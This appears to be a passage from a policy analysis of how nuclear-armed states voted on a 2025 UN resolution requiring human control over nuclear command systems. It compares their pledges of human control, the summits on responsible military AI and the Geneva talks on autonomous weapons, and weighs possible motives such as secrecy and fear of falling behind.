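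The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it.

| State | Vote | Reason given | Commitment to human control |
|---|---|---|---|
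| Russia | Against | Premature; no agreed definitions; nuclear-armed states should talk first | None specific to AI; doctrine reserves the decision for the president |
| France | Against | Text says too little about AI's benefits | Joint pledge of 2022, repeated in 2025 |
| Britain | Against | Same statement as France | Joint pledge of 2022, repeated in 2025 |
| Israel | Against | No known public reason | None known |
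| North Korea | Against | No known public reason | None known |
| India | Abstained | Unclear concepts; AI could improve NC3 | Statement of November 2025 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Too narrow; ignores differences between states | No national pledge known; reportedly endorsed a 2024 summit text |

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), made on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, repeats the three countries' promise of human control but says they could not support the resolution because, in their view, it said too little about AI's potential benefits. The complaint has some basis, since the resolution mentions AI's benefits for verifying disarmament and reducing risk but not for improving early warning or communications. However, Australia and Switzerland made much the same criticism and voted yes, while Japan, which also wanted more balance, abstained. So France and Britain probably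 had further reasons for voting no.

In a longer explanation, Russia's delegate said it was counterproductive to separate nuclear AI from the wider subject of strategic stability, and that such sensitive talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He also called the initiative "clearly premature" because governments had not agreed on what AI or human control meant.

Definitions of AI do vary. Mennesson and Harjani, writing in January 2026 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, count only systems that learn from large sets of data as AI, not those that follow rules written in advance. Perimeter, the semi-automatic Soviet launch system, contains no AI by that definition, based on retired officers' descriptions of it. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, use a much broader definition that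 covers any computing technique that solves complex problems once reserved for human thought, which might include Perimeter. But the Assembly's central demand applies to all NC3 systems, with or without AI, so states could have accepted it without agreeing on a definition of AI, though they would still have needed to agree on what human control requires.

According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and how much they disclose. RSIS doesn't say which risks Pakistan had in mind, but the first objection could cover the use of AI to find missile launchers, which Pakistani scholars fear from India. Of all the reasons these states gave, this objection could most easily include a concern about the survival of nuclear forces.

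India told the committee on 3 November that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". It added that the use of AI in NC3 needed more discussion, that AI might improve these systems, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. The first statement comes close to the declaration that retired general Prakash Menon proposed in 2023, but India made it in a few seconds between remarks on other resolutions and did not present it as a new policy.

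Israel and North Korea spoke at length about other nuclear resolutions. Israel discussed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, the test-ban treaty and a ban on producing fissile material. North Korea told the committee on 30 October that its status as a nuclear-armed state was irreversible and that no resolution should open its right to these weapons to discussion. That reasoning would lead it to oppose almost any UN rule about its nuclear command, whatever its provisions on AI.

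### How far the pledges go

France, Britain and the United States first jointly pledged human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use in a 2022 paper for an NPT review conference. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in narrower terms, that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States reaffirmed its commitment after Biden left office, joining France and Britain in restating the 2022 wording in October 2025.

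The differences in wording would matter in a crisis. If an AI system analyzed satellite data and reported 40 incoming missiles, the Biden–Xi wording would require only that the president decide how to respond. The 2022 wording would also require people to take part in producing the report, because it informs the decision. The Assembly's demand is the widest, covering the whole command system, including radio links and software with no direct part in the decision.

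None of the three texts specifies how much a person must understand or how long they must have to think. A president who had two minutes to accept or reject an AI warning would comply with the wording of every pledge.

Russia has joined neither pledge. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which rules out a machine deciding alone but leaves open how much a machine may influence him. North Korea's 2022 law provides for an automatic strike, which may allow a launch without a human decision. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it would find it hard to promise human control over them.

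### What happened in 2026

Public reports do not yet show whether the 81st session produced a successor to resolution 80/23, or whether the NPT review conference in the spring of 2026 agreed on anything about AI. An NPT agreement could apply to only three of the seven states, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Pakistan told the First Committee in 2025 that conclusions from NPT review conferences do not bind it.

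States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control elsewhere. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. They did so on 4 December 2026, at the first conference to review the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, but this is weak evidence of their views on AI because they reject the treaty itself. India, Pakistan and Israel had each told the First Committee the year before that they were not bound by it.

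### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments have also discussed the subject outside the UN, at summits on responsible AI in the military domain. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a "call to action", according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. France and Britain signed, and Pakistan reportedly did too, but India did not. Israel attended without signing, and the Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. Human rights experts complained that the statement was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones.

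The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, dealt more directly with nuclear weapons. Its "Blueprint for Action" repeated the promise France, Britain and the United States made in 2022 about human control of these weapons. About 60 states endorsed it, including France, Britain and, reportedly, Pakistan. China and India did not. If the reports are right, Pakistan had already accepted human control of nuclear weapons in principle when it abstained on resolution 80/23. That would fit its complaint that the resolution was too narrow rather than wrong.

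Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, from Geopolitechs, cites a Chinese newspaper's count that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. Press reports named France and Britain among the signatories. The United States and China declined to sign. Waldersee reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that delegates blamed some of the hesitation to sign on tension between Washington and its European allies.

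Another explanation was what the version of the story in Dawn called a "prisoner's dilemma". All governments might be safer if they all accepted limits on military AI, but each fears accepting limits that its rivals ignore. This is the closest that reports of these meetings come to describing a fear of falling behind. This fear can affect a state that is ahead as much as one that is behind, since the state that is ahead also has a position to lose.

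### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats usually describe autonomous weapons as those that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on. States have discussed them for more than a decade, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. The talks do not cover nuclear command, but they show how the same governments approach human control when their nuclear weapons are not at issue.

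Bruun and colleagues describe long arguments in 2025 over which weapons any new rules should cover. Russia and Israel, along with the United States and China, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. Most states wanted to drop it, because keeping it might exempt weapons that only damage objects. That exemption could matter for deterrence, because a drone that blinds an early-warning radar or wrecks an unoccupied missile truck kills nobody but could help disarm a nuclear-armed state. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a compromise that would have kept the word but made clear that weapons that only damage objects were not excluded, and Israel showed some early support for it.

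India wanted the definition to cover only weapons that can identify, select and attack a target. It feared that if identifying were left out, the rules might extend to ordinary guided missiles. Britain replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Russia's nuclear torpedo Poseidon would probably fall outside either version, because people choose its target before launch.

The states also disagreed about what the law already requires. Pakistan argued that the laws of war implicitly require human control and judgment. France and ten other European states said that the degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances. India and Israel had reservations about the chair's compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and asked whether it would apply during design and deployment as well as use.

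By September 2025, 42 states, including France and Pakistan, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* points out that Britain did not join them, although it had repeatedly called Geneva its preferred forum. The talks ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop rules by 2028. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russian opposition weakened the result.

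The Assembly divided similarly in two other votes on 1 December 2025. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 to 6, and against one on military AI in general, which passed by 167 to 5. The second resolution set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in 2026. France, Britain, India and Pakistan did not vote against either resolution or abstain, according to the United Nations list. France and Britain therefore seem willing to discuss military AI at the UN as long as the discussion does not cover their nuclear command.

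### Why a "no" does not reveal fear

How far a state lags in AI does not explain its vote on resolution 80/23. The United States, which leads the field, voted against it, as did North Korea. China, a few months behind the United States, abstained, as did India and Pakistan, which are much further behind. Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it, though neither has nuclear weapons.

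The United States' votes also show how much a vote can depend on the forum. In 2024 it supported a resolution on military AI similar to one it opposed a year later. The presidency had changed between the two votes, though the country had not fallen behind in AI. Explaining the later vote, the United States said the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI. Klare links this to President Trump's aim of global dominance in the technology.

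Secrecy is a more likely motive for several of the seven. A government that publishes a policy on AI in its nuclear command invites questions about what the AI does there, and the answers might help an enemy attack it. Others may want to keep their options open. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that nuclear-armed states resist even non-binding resolutions because these create expectations about how a responsible state behaves. A government with no plans to automate anything today may still not want the Assembly to hold it to that position in 2040.

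Fear of falling behind could lead a state to support or oppose a rule against automation. A state that expected its rivals to automate first might support the rule, since it would give up little and its rivals would give up more. One that doubted its leaders would survive a first strike might prefer to keep the option of automatic retaliation. North Korea's vote is consistent with this fear of a first strike, but equally with its refusal to let the UN discuss its weapons at all.

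At the UN, Russia has complained about unequal access to AI, but in a debate about civilian technology. On 24 or 25 November 2026, the General Assembly's economic committee adopted a Russian draft resolution on governing AI, which leaves out military uses, by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. North Korea co-sponsored it. According to Kommersant, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said the resolution's supporters wanted a digital future free of dictates from a few countries and corporations. The state news site Vesti says the drafters wanted wider access to AI for developing countries and no monopoly for chosen states or companies.
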